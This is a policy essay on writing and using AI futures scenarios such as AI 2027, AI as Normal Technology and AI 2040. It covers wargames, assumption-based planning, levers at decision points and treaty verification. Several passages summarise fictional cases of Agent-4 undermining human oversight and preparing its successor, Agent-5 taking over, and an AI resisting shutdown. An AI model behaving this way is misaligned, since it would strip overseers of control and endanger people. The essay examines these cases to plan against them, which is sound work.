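The exercises have also produced ideas that the writers had missed. In one, players asked their advanced AI to invent a reliable lie detector. Leaders negotiating a treaty could then be questioned daily about whether they knew of any violation, which made an agreement easier to trust. The president also used the device to test his officials' loyalty and found that many were disloyal, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team had not been thinking about the technology before. The game is not evidence that such a device will work, but it gives writers a reason to consider what would happen if it did.

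*Intelligence Rising*, which researchers have developed since 2018, started as a similar game with a longer horizon. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes the original version, in which players take the parts of powerful actors, choose their actions freely and advance two years per turn, with an expert facilitator. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers found that a race between technology companies generally emerges. In the game, the companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally, and governments that believe they are losing sometimes turn to military action.

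A pattern that recurs across many games deserves more weight than any single result. But players are usually not the people they represent. Participants in the AI Futures Project's game have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists, who may share a mistaken idea of what the Chinese government wants. Results also depend on the starting position, since a game that opens with a stolen model and a close race will probably contain more conflict than one that opens with a large lead.

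### The drafting of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Alexander explain in their foreword that the team wrote the first period, up to the middle of 2025, then kept asking what would happen next and wrote each following period until they reached the end. They then threw the draft away and started again, many times. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to play several games and used them for inspiration. They considered turning one of the games into the scenario, but decided to write their own.

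The draft that became the published version dates from December 2024. More than 100 people commented on it in the largest round of review, and the team spent the next few months addressing the comments. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. After publication, the AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the scenario substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative. Paying critics is sensible because careful criticism of a long scenario takes hours, and people rarely do it for free.

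The team also published supplements on when AI would automate programming, how fast progress would then become, how much computing power would be available, what goals AI systems might have, and how well companies could protect their models. It developed these over many months while writing the story. The story's figures came directly from an early forecast of computing power, and the work on AI goals shaped Agent-4's goals. The security research mostly confirmed that a theft was likely. The timelines research came too late to set the dates, though it helped push Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI from 2027 to 2028. The writers still thought 2027 the single most likely year, and they kept it because moving everything by a year would have taken a long time and changed few of the implications.

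The supplements therefore support some parts of the scenario much better than others, and readers should not treat the whole story as the output of a model. The team also did not fully agree on the scenario's pace. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander suggested that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, since he and some of his colleagues expected slower progress. Any group writing a single scenario has to choose one pace, and should say whose view it reflects.

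### How much detail is enough

*AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, and few others can spare that much time. The AI Futures Project thinks even a one-page scenario is better than none, and Kokotajlo has asked optimists to write scenarios at least a tenth as detailed as his. People can also save effort by accepting most of an existing scenario and writing their own continuation from the point where they disagree.

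Detail is useful when it forces the writer to face a question. When Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, he had to decide how chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull, approved answers and that customers would then demand more personality. He says he would not have thought about this without working through the scenario year by year. But he admits in it that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted.

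To test whether a detail matters, a writer can change it and see whether anyone in the story would act differently. If DeepCent were two years behind OpenBrain instead of two months, the committee could suspend Agent-4 with little risk of losing the lead, so the size of the lead needs a number and a justification. *AI 2027* also has JD Vance win the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that this was only a best guess and that readers shouldn't make much of it. A scenario could leave out the president's name unless the plot depends on who holds the office. Names and near-term laws also go out of date quickly. An early draft assumed that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would become law, but it failed.

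Readers cannot tell from the story alone which details the writer is sure of. The writer can mark those details in footnotes and supplements, which is especially important because a vivid account tends to make its writer overconfident.

### Who should write

Kokotajlo would most like to see scenarios from people inside AI companies, many of whom he believes expect something like *AI 2027* but are too busy to write it down. He would also like optimists to explain, with dates, how developers will make AI safe and who will control it. People from other fields would notice different mistakes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog who works in hardware complained that writers with a software background overestimate how quickly factories, chips and robots improve. He advised the project to recruit someone with a couple of decades of experience in the physical side of the industry.

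The survey by Kieslich and colleagues on AI and the news drew on a much more varied set of writers, in three groups of about 40. All three groups raised concerns about job losses, factual errors and the difficulty of telling truth from fiction. Hacking and the loss of control over AI, for example, came up only among technology developers, while only news consumers wrote about mental harm and weariness with the media. Some of these differences may be chance because each group was small, and most respondents were white and well educated. Still, a team made up only of developers could easily have missed the consumers' concerns.

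Their experience also helps anyone who plans to collect stories from the public. In a trial, respondents struggled to imagine characters with unfamiliar lives, so the researchers told each group to write about someone in its own role. They asked for stories that were creative, specific, believable and plausible, and paid a bonus for the best tenth. Of 156 stories, they removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that they suspected a language model had written. For *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), the same researchers have since asked lawyers and ordinary citizens in Europe and the United States to write about AI in legal disputes. Stories of this length are good for finding harms that experts overlook, but they are too short to follow several governments and companies through a series of decisions. A small team would still have to work the best ideas into a longer scenario.

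### What language models add

Language models can write any number of such stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) had a model write 300-word stories about AI and the news, set in the United States in 2029. The prompt forbade closing lessons, characters who reflect on what the story means, and solutions. Forbidding solutions suits a study of harms, but it would remove the decisions that someone looking for levers needs. In a follow-up, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a model rewrote stories as if a certain policy were in force, such as a duty on publishers to provide tools that identify AI-written articles.

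A hundred AI-generated scenarios may cover fewer futures than a dozen written by different people. When Kieslich and colleagues tried ChatGPT on their own task, it often gave its stories a very similar structure, which they then used to spot suspicious entries.

The evidence on quality is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) asked a model what could make business schools obsolete and how a school might respond. The researchers judged most of the answers to be about as good as a business student's, but the model named AI companies as an important party that a human planner might have missed. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) compared experts and laypeople who wrote short stories about people using software, with or without an AI assistant. Laypeople wrote 14 of the 25 best-rated stories, 12 of them with the assistant. The study could not show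 that the assistant improved quality overall, though many laypeople said it helped them get started and stay focused.

Both tests used models that are now well behind the best, and neither involved a long chain of decisions by rival governments, so they are a poor guide to how well a current model would draft a scenario like *AI 2027*. Even if a model drafted one very well, a person who handed over the whole task would lose much of the benefit, since participants in Lifland's workshop valued the writing most and Kokotajlo found his best questions by writing. A model is probably more useful as one of the critics, asked which actor is missing from the draft or which step is hardest to believe.

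## Finding the assumptions a scenario rests on

Writers explain the events that change a story because readers would otherwise ask why they happened. *AI 2027*, for example, explains why China steals a model and why OpenBrain's chief executive wants to keep Agent-4 running. But the plot doesn't need a cause for anything that stays the same throughout, so writers rarely defend it and readers rarely question it. In *AI 2027*, the strongest AI always comes from an organisation with enormous data centres, and the story doesn't show what would happen if a much smaller group could build it.

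Sets of scenarios have a similar problem, because comparing the scenarios doesn't draw attention to a factor that is the same in all of them. AI keeps improving until 2030 in all five of the British government's futures, so a department that works only with that set never has to plan for a standstill.

Many of a scenario's premises are harmless. A *load-bearing assumption* is one whose failure would change the scenario's outcome or the advice a reader draws from it. Anyone looking for levers needs to find these assumptions, because an action's success in the story may depend on an unstated premise.

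### Where hidden assumptions about AI usually lie

Two technical assumptions are common. One is that today's methods, which train very large neural networks with ever more computing power, will keep producing better systems. The other is that AI will learn to do AI research and greatly speed it up. The second can fail even if the first holds. For example, an AI might write all of a company's code while the company's researchers still wait weeks for each experiment to finish.

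In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kokotajlo and two colleagues set out their views with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the world much more gradually. Both sides think that until AI can do virtually everything people can, automating one part of research will leave another as the bottleneck, so research as a whole will speed up only moderately. Kokotajlo's side expects a dramatic acceleration once AI does all the research, but Narayanan and Kapoor think building such a capable AI will itself require feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace.

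The usual economic assumption is that people will quickly adopt better AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that people don't necessarily use a tool just because it is available. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But barriers to adoption can also disappear quickly, as when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

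Political assumptions concern who has the authority to decide, whether states pursue their interests, and whether a government can carry out what it decides. Writers easily overlook the last. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that veto points accumulated over decades have made it hard for the American federal government to act. If they are right, a scenario in which Washington strengthens the defences of thousands of hospitals within a year needs more explanation than one in which the president signs an order. Plan A in *AI 2040* also assumes a lot about politics, since it needs both Washington and Beijing to act decisively.

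A scenario may also assume that somebody would notice how far AI has advanced. Any lever that depends on officials seeing the danger in time rests on this assumption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, considers AI companies best placed to measure how far AI has automated their research. The companies may keep the results private because of competition or fear of regulation, which would leave outsiders to guess from indirect signs. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people might be unable to tell that artificial general intelligence had been built, because the concept is so imprecise.

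### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a procedure for exposing such premises while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, define an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
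2. Mark those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period that the plan covers.
3. Give each of these a warning sign that would show it is failing.
4. Look for shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, or more likely to fail if the planners would prefer that.
5. Look for hedging actions, which prepare the organisation now in case the assumption fails anyway.

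In his later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging actions with the example of someone who has a dinner date and an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action. Asking a neighbour in advance whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

Planners often leave their most important assumptions unstated. Dewar and colleagues read the Army's draft concept for future warfare, interviewed its developers and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions. Fifteen were explicit in the documents and eight were implicit. Of the nine assumptions the researchers published as examples, they judged only the implicit ones to be arguably load-bearing. One of these was that American long-range weapons would be effective.

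To find implicit assumptions, the team looked for statements that reflect a choice. An army's promise to train the best soldiers reveals little, because every army wants good soldiers. But if an army stresses attack over defence, it must expect attack to be more effective, and an analyst can ask why. The analyst can ask the same about the choices of characters in a scenario. For example, OpenBrain trains Agent-1 to be especially good at AI research, which makes sense only if faster research gives a company a greater advantage than a better product would.

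People may also know they are making an assumption but prefer not to discuss it. The Army's planners took for granted that the United States would still have a separate army in 15 years. Writers at an AI company might similarly avoid asking whether the government will take over the company.

For the second step, Dewar's team asked 16 people at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine they had slept for 30 years. Before guessing what the Army's job had become, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions. The questions showed what they thought might have changed. For example, one asked whether the United Nations was now strong enough militarily to enforce its decisions. A scenario writer could ask AI experts which ten questions they would put to somebody from 2035. The team also warned against deleting an assumption just because its failure seems unlikely. Planners might once have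 dismissed the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe for that reason.

The researchers illustrate the later steps with a decision Shell faced before RAND developed the method. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform at the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to open no more than 35% of their oil and gas markets to the Soviet Union. Better relations could end that agreement and let in cheap Soviet gas. Shell's planners identified reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise would be a warning sign. Shell could do little to shape Soviet politics, so it hedged by making an extra effort to reduce the platform's cost.

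The procedure can produce more actions than anyone can take at once. Dewar and colleagues therefore ask whether a warning sign is likely to appear early enough for an action to take effect. If not, they ask whether the action would still help after the assumption had failed. If it would not, planners should consider acting now.

Most evidence for the method comes from its developers, who concede that nobody can prove the worth of a planning method in the short term. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. This result is a reason to try the method, but it does not show how many surprises the method prevents.

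### The procedure applied to *AI 2027*

The reader has to supply a plan, because a scenario is not one. Suppose an American official wants people to stay in control of AI and uses *AI 2027* as a guide. In the original ending, OpenBrain races on and loses control. The official would like some of the assumptions behind that ending to fail, so a shaping action that breaks one of them is a candidate lever.

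The dates depend most on the assumption that automation makes research much faster. Kokotajlo and Alexander include the time experiments take in Agent-4's fiftyfold speed-up, so they have considered that bottleneck and judged that AI can largely overcome it. If they are wrong and research never exceeds the threefold speed-up that Agent-2 reaches, the work Agent-4 does in four months would take more than five years. OpenBrain might still lose control eventually, but the committee would have years instead of weeks to study its models.

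Kokotajlo and Alexander also assume that training gives Agent-4 goals its makers did not intend, and that available tests cannot show whether this has happened. If training worked as intended, superintelligence would still arrive on the same date, but it would obey whoever controlled OpenBrain. The official would then have to worry about what a few executives and politicians might do with it, and better tests of its goals would not help with that.

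A third assumption is that a rival stays close behind. Even a long lead over DeepCent might not end the race, because OpenBrain has other competitors, some of them American, that are three to nine months behind when the story opens. The US government could order the American companies to stop too, but not a Chinese one. So the race would probably end only if someone had the legal power to give that order and was willing to use it.

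In the story, businesses also adopt AI quickly. By late 2026, AI has taken some jobs, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. If most businesses ignored AI instead, the outcome could still happen, because the plot depends mainly on OpenBrain's own researchers using it. Wider adoption matters to the outcome only because it affects funding. If disappointing sales persuaded investors to stop paying for data centres, the later models would arrive late or not at all.

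The last assumption is that OpenBrain's safety team notices something wrong and the news gets out. Without the odd test results and the leaked memo, the committee would have no reason to consider stopping Agent-4. That would rule out the alternative ending, in which people keep control, and leave only the original one. Unlike the first three assumptions, this is one the official wants to protect.

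Adoption drops out at the second step, apart from its effect on funding. The other four might lead to entries like these, which are candidates for further testing:

| Assumption | Warning sign that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation makes research much faster | AI does more of the research, but models improve no faster | Limit the computing power that companies may use for automated research | Design oversight that can last for decades if superintelligence comes late |
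| Tests cannot reveal a model's goals | Tests reliably expose models that researchers have secretly trained to deceive | Pay independent teams to develop such tests | Decide who may give orders to an obedient superintelligence |
| A Chinese rival stays close | DeepCent falls further behind with each new model | Protect OpenBrain's models against theft | Prepare the legal power to halt American competitors |
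| Staff notice problems and word gets out | OpenBrain restricts access to test results or punishes staff who raise concerns | Protect whistleblowers by law | Have outside auditors inspect models regularly, whether or not anyone complains |

Each action adds its own assumptions. Dewar describes a company that answers a competitor by modernising its factory in a novel way. The company then depends on deliveries of new equipment and on interest rates staying stable for three years, neither of which mattered before. Similarly, protecting OpenBrain's models against theft would require the company to accept slower work while competitors pressed ahead. An official who adds that action to a plan should return to the first step and list the assumptions behind it.

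### The premises of "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. Their central premise is that an advance in AI affects society only through a long chain of causes, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides this chain into four stages. A new method, such as the language model, leads to a product, such as an AI code editor. Individuals then use the product to create simple apps, and eventually people adapt more deeply, perhaps by making highly personalised software.

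Each stage can delay the next. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of American air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. They think many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so an AI could not remove those limits by improving its own design. They therefore barely discussed self-improving AI in the original essay, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

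Their view of safety rests on different premises. They believe developers can control AI without much difficulty, and without first giving it the right goals. They acknowledge that an attacker who wants to misuse AI does not have to wait for slow organisations to adopt it, but they argue that society can strengthen its defences quickly enough. A reader can therefore accept that AI will change the economy slowly and still reject their conclusions about danger. The writer Derek Thompson does, which is why they wrote their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

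These premises are a reason to look for levers outside AI companies. Kapoor and Narayanan want hospitals, schools and power grid operators to use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and suppliers to screen orders for synthetic biological material more carefully. These measures would do little to help OpenBrain's committee decide about Agent-4. Protecting the best models from theft looks much less valuable on Kapoor and Narayanan's premises, since they think publicly available AI is at most a few months behind.

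Kokotajlo's team has pressed them for concrete scenarios of 2035 or 2045. They have declined, saying that this kind of forecasting makes sense only within that team's worldview and that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures. That is a good reason not to write a single forecast, but they could still write scenarios that show which choices they mean and who would have to make them.

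### The declared assumptions of *AI Scenarios 2030*

The Government Office for Science states some of its premises openly, which makes them easier to examine. The most important is that Britain introduces no new AI policy. Since the government will surely do something by 2030, the five futures show what Britain may face without a policy response. The Office warns that AI could then cause serious, potentially existential harm, and says that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

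The scenarios do include other governments, however. Competition or cooperation between America and China is built into each one. A British department that hoped to change American policy would first have to work out which parts of a scenario depended on that policy.

The Office also connects adoption to capability. In most of its futures, commercial and security pressures and AI's growing autonomy and reliability drive rapid adoption, although some barriers remain in all of them. Every future that scores at least 3 for capability scores at least 4 for adoption, so none combines very capable AI with slow adoption, the combination Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

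This gap makes some levers harder to find. A health department might want to know whether training staff or changing its purchasing rules would help hospitals use a capable AI system they had so far ignored. The set has no future in which to test that, because people already use AI widely in every future where it is very capable. The department could write the missing future by keeping Augmented Growth's capability score of 3 and lowering adoption to 1. It would then have to reconsider the economic boom, which depends on people using AI.

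### What the list will miss

No list of assumptions is complete. Dewar says a significant plan contains dozens or hundreds of assumptions, most of them as safe as assuming the sun will rise. Dewar and colleagues expect planners to find more of the important assumptions each time they repeat the exercise.

The assumptions that everyone in an organisation shares are the hardest for its members to see. In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to depend on the economic boom continuing. He was taken aback, then agreed that the company should consider a downturn. The market turned down before the company had finished considering it. Success can also hide an assumption, because people keep following a plan that works and forget what made it work.

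Outsiders can help find missing assumptions. Dewar suggests giving them the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add any that seem obvious to them. These outsiders should come from beyond AI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues complain that the field draws on a narrow range of disciplines, and recommend bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists, historians of technology and researchers who study complex systems.

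A critic who starts from different premises may still misread the list. When Scott Alexander replied to *AI as Normal Technology*, he treated self-improving AI as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They felt he had mostly talked past them, and they prefer moderated conversations, where each side can ask what the other means.

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Kokotajlo's team disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about all three. They disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI, which is partly a question of fact, so better measurements could narrow the disagreement. They also disagree about whether automated research can overcome outside bottlenecks, which is a question of theory, and the evidence may come only when companies try to automate research. Measurements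 can't settle their disagreement about whether governments should restrict AI companies before any harm has occurred, because the answer depends partly on how much one values liberty.

Comparing rival scenarios reveals only the assumptions on which they differ. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the two camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future but found none. Asterisk reports that both camps expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, and that neither would be very surprised if it still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Because the camps disagree about so much else, their agreement is some evidence for those views, but comparing their accounts gives a reader no reason to question the views they share.

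Dewar and colleagues recommend writing a fictional world in which one load-bearing assumption has already failed. The writer should also change any premises that depend on that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027* may produce an inconsistent one. If automated research never exceeds three times the old pace, for instance, the writer has to reconsider whether investors keep paying for data centres, whether a two-month lead still frightens the White House, and whether Agent-4 exists by 2027.

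## Finding levers in a scenario

A branch point is the natural place to look for a lever, since events could go more than one way there. But people facing a decision can only take the options open to them at that moment, and those often depend on what somebody did years earlier. The search therefore starts at the branch point and works backwards:

1. Mark each branch point in the scenario.
2. Name the person or body that decides there, and anyone who could overrule them.
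3. List what they could do differently, including options that nobody in the story considers.
4. For each option, write down what must already exist before they can take it, such as information, equipment, trained people or legal authority.
5. Ask who could supply each missing item, how long that would take, and when they would have to start.

Each answer to the last question is a candidate lever. If nobody could supply an item directly, the reader works backwards through its prerequisites until reaching one that a named person or organisation could begin today.

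### The decision over Agent-4

The clearest branch point in *AI 2027* comes in autumn 2027, when the committee of officials and company leaders must decide what to do about Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind. In the AI Futures Project's account, OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using the model, but shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and give China the lead.

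Kokotajlo and Alexander wrote a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending from this point. In the slowdown, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the American government centralises computing power and brings outside oversight into OpenBrain. Outside researchers join the safety work, and OpenBrain switches to designs that preserve the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, so that people can read it. The table lists what these options and two others require.

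| Option for the committee | What must already exist | Who could supply it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Go back to Agent-3 | Research and security systems that still work without Agent-4 | OpenBrain, before it gives Agent-4 that work |
| Find out what Agent-4 wants | A model whose reasoning people can read | OpenBrain, when it chooses the model's design |
| Bring in outside researchers | Experts with security clearance who know the models | OpenBrain and the government, months earlier |
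| Slow every American company | Legal authority over all of them | Congress, probably a year or more earlier |
| Agree on a pause with China | Equipment that shows whether each side is complying | Engineers in both countries, one to two years earlier |

The committee can produce almost nothing in the middle column within a few weeks. The estimate of one to two years in the last row comes from Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Someone would therefore have had to start work on the equipment between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026 for it to be ready when the committee meets.

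The committee may also have less control than its formal powers suggest. According to a summary of Kokotajlo and Alexander's scenario, by this stage people at OpenBrain have less and less say in the work, and Agent-4 has begun to undermine their oversight and prepare to shape its successor, Agent-5. In the race ending, Agent-5 takes over within about a month. *AI 2027 Response* argues that this is too fast. It gives Agent-4 only a 7.4% chance of learning within a month how to make a successor share its goals, and suggests that Agent-4 would probably delay building a replacement it could not trust. A slower takeover would give the committee more time, though not necessarily better evidence.

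A vote to shut Agent-4 down helps only if the shutdown succeeds. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops the premise that OpenBrain discovers the problem and turns the model off. A commenter praised it for exploring two assumptions, one about Agent-4's resistance and one about the American government's competence. The scenario also gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind, so a committee that can stop only OpenBrain would mostly change which company faces the problem next.

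The people who could prepare the earlier levers in 2026 have much weaker reasons to spend money or political capital on them, because nobody in the story has Agent-4's odd test results yet. An early lever is therefore more attractive if it takes little money and political capital or is useful for some other purpose. Readable reasoning, for example, would help OpenBrain find ordinary faults in its models even if none of them ever schemed.

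### Scenario scrutiny

A reader who already favours a policy can work in the opposite direction. In scenario scrutiny, the reader tries to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for the places where the story breaks down. The AI Futures Project gives six weaknesses that this can expose:

- Applause lights. Someone calls for the democratic, multinational development of human-level AI, but has no particular arrangement in mind. Writing the story would force them to decide, for instance, which countries vote and what they vote on.
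- Bad analogies. Workers displaced by earlier machines moved to new jobs, so a government plans to retrain people displaced by AI. But an AI that can do all mental work may soon do the jobs they retrain for as well.
- Unexamined consequences. A strategy to beat China to human-level AI doesn't include what America would do with its lead.
- Optimistic assumptions. A treaty works only if countries that were racing the day before stop looking for a way out. The writer should also ask what happens if AI is harder to control than expected, if a company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or if China has time to build its own chip industry.
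- Inconsistencies. Two countries agree to a pause before anybody has the technology to check it.
- Missing what is important. A law makes AI companies liable for harm, but would not help OpenBrain's committee.

A policy can survive this scrutiny and still be bad. The AI Futures Project compares the scrutiny to asking a construction firm to include a blueprint and a cost estimate with its bid. Those documents aren't enough to win the contract, but they make unrealistic bids easier to spot. Failing to write the story doesn't prove the policy is bad either, because the writer may lack imagination or know too little about the field. The failure is stronger evidence against the policy if its supporters have also tried to write the story and got stuck.

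Kokotajlo also wants plans to be tested against opponents. In an interview with Lawfare recorded on 3 August 2026, he described how Japanese commanders played out their plan for the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one game, the player commanding the American fleet waited to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The commanders dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans didn't know they were coming, which was the same optimistic assumption the game had exposed. The Americans did know, and won the battle in much the same way.

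### Why verification had to come before the pause

The AI Futures Project found one of its most important levers by accident. It noticed that the pause in its draft of *AI 2040* depended on verification technology that did not yet exist, so it added a crash programme to develop that technology. Without a way to check compliance, each government would have a strong motive to continue AI development in secret and would know that the other had the same motive.

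Some checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Mechanisms on the chips could also confirm their location remotely. Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, so verifying a pause on training also requires devices that can tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

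The cost is small by the industry's standards. In a summary of their interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. As first steps, IFP, an American think tank, proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help lead a consortium with industry to set up hardware for testing, launch prize competitions funded by philanthropists and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without needing other countries' consent.

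The discovery showed that people outside government could act. Only governments can agree to a pause, but engineers and funders can work on the verification equipment years before negotiations begin. If they wait until leaders want a deal, the leaders may have to choose between an agreement they cannot check and no agreement.

### Liability and other marginal policies

Strict liability would make AI companies pay for the harm their systems cause, even if the companies had been careful. The AI Futures Project imagines that Congress passed such a law in 2026 and asks how it would affect the decision over Agent-4. The law may have prevented some risky public releases, but OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally and fears losing to DeepCent. There may also be no court left to enforce the law if the company loses control of superintelligent AI.

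Supporters of liability have two good replies. They may be worried mainly about criminals who misuse AI, in which case courts survive to enforce the law and companies have reason to prevent the harm. Or they may see liability as a marginal policy that solves part of the problem within a larger package. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies and objects only to people who fear a race to build misaligned AI but still offer liability as the answer.

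To test a marginal policy, the project suggests adding it to the scenario the reader considers most likely. If the ending stays the same, the reader looks for a scenario in which the policy matters, then asks how likely that scenario is and how much they had to change the original story. For liability, the change would be small. Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help criminals break into hospital computers. If the company expects to pay for the damage, it may delay the release until it has better safeguards. Liability is a plausible lever in that story, so its failure to stop Agent-4 is no reason to leave it out of a package that also deals with misuse.

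### An experiment with and without a regulation

Researchers can show other people the same story with and without a policy, instead of relying on the writer's own judgement of it. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos did this for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains transparency duties, such as telling people when AI has produced certain content. They asked GPT-4 to write three stories about each of 50 harms that AI might do through the news. They then gave the model the text of Article 50 and asked it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force.

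Two of the researchers checked whether the stories depicted the intended harms and kept 117 pairs, which covered 39 of the 50 harms. The researchers recruited 249 people in the United States and removed 15 who failed attention checks. The remaining 234 each read three pairs, so six people rated every pair. Half of each pair's readers saw the original first and half saw the rewritten version first. They rated both from 1 to 5.

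| What readers rated | Average for the original | Average change with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| How many people it could affect | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| How specific it is to vulnerable people | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| Plausibility of the story | 3.94 | −0.03 |

The law seemed most effective against copyright problems, where average severity fell by 0.89, and harms to autonomy, such as people losing control over what they read, where it fell by 0.72. The researchers found no significant change for education, security or social cohesion. The results for individual topics are less certain than the overall averages because some depend on very few stories, with three pairs about copyright and six about security. The researchers also compared ten themes on four ratings each, and about two of those 40 comparisons would normally look significant by chance even if the law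 had no effect.

In the original story of one pair, a character called Mary cannot escape a stream of partisan news. In the rewritten story, labels on AI-generated articles prompt her to question them and look for opposing arguments by human writers. Readers judged this version much less severe, by two points on average. But GPT-4 made up Mary's response to the labels. A version in which she ignored them would have been just as consistent with the law, and readers would probably have rated it differently.

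The experiment therefore measures how people perceive a policy's effects in a story that already assumes those effects. It cannot show whether publishers would comply or whether labels would change what anyone reads. The researchers did not include a rewrite based on an irrelevant law, so some of the improvement may come from asking a model to rewrite a bleak story with any new law in it. Readers also knew that the second story was a new version of the first, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted to find.

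The method is still useful for generating ideas. For example, the ratings provided some weak evidence that labels might make people more tired of the news, because they add another thing to think about. The researchers recommend the method for brainstorming, before more expensive tests such as pilot programmes. Their results about the model are out of date, because they used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Its failure to write a suitable story about discrimination, for instance, is little evidence of what current models can do.

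### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the fullest application of scenario scrutiny so far. It follows one policy from its adoption to its consequences more than a decade later. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team wrote it under the rule that the American government makes only good choices, but everyone else acts in character and tries to thwart America when that benefits them.

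In 2027, Congress passes a modest law on AI transparency. By 2028, AI is the main issue in the presidential election, and the candidates argue over five plans, which Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare in order of speed:

| Plan | What America does | Does it make a deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months but keeps its lead | No |
| B | Slows down and holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | No |
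| A | Develops AI slowly and openly, under mutual inspection | Yes |
| S | Shuts advanced AI development down | Yes |

He estimates America's current lead at about six months, so Plan C can gain only a little time. In the scenario, the new president adopts Plan A and reaches an agreement with China.

The agreement starts with chips. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced ones, so the two governments can have every new chip sent to a data centre that both inspect. Most existing chips are in huge buildings that are hard to hide, and sales records help trace the others. Alexander reports the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.

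In this scenario, there are two types of data centre. One type only serves customers, whose conversations stay private. Its chips have slow connections between them, which makes training a new model there very inefficient. Companies do all their research and training in the other type, and publish everything they do there. Inspectors can then see whether companies follow the rules, and independent scientists can look for dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the hope in its subtitle: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication also makes it harder for a company to give its chatbot a hidden political agenda, and helps companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls the best AI.

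During the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be, stopping at roughly the level of the best human experts. They have AIs at this level work on making superintelligence safe, inside data centres designed to prevent the AIs from escaping. Around 2040, when people are confident that this work has succeeded, they allow superintelligence. If it has not succeeded, the pause can continue.

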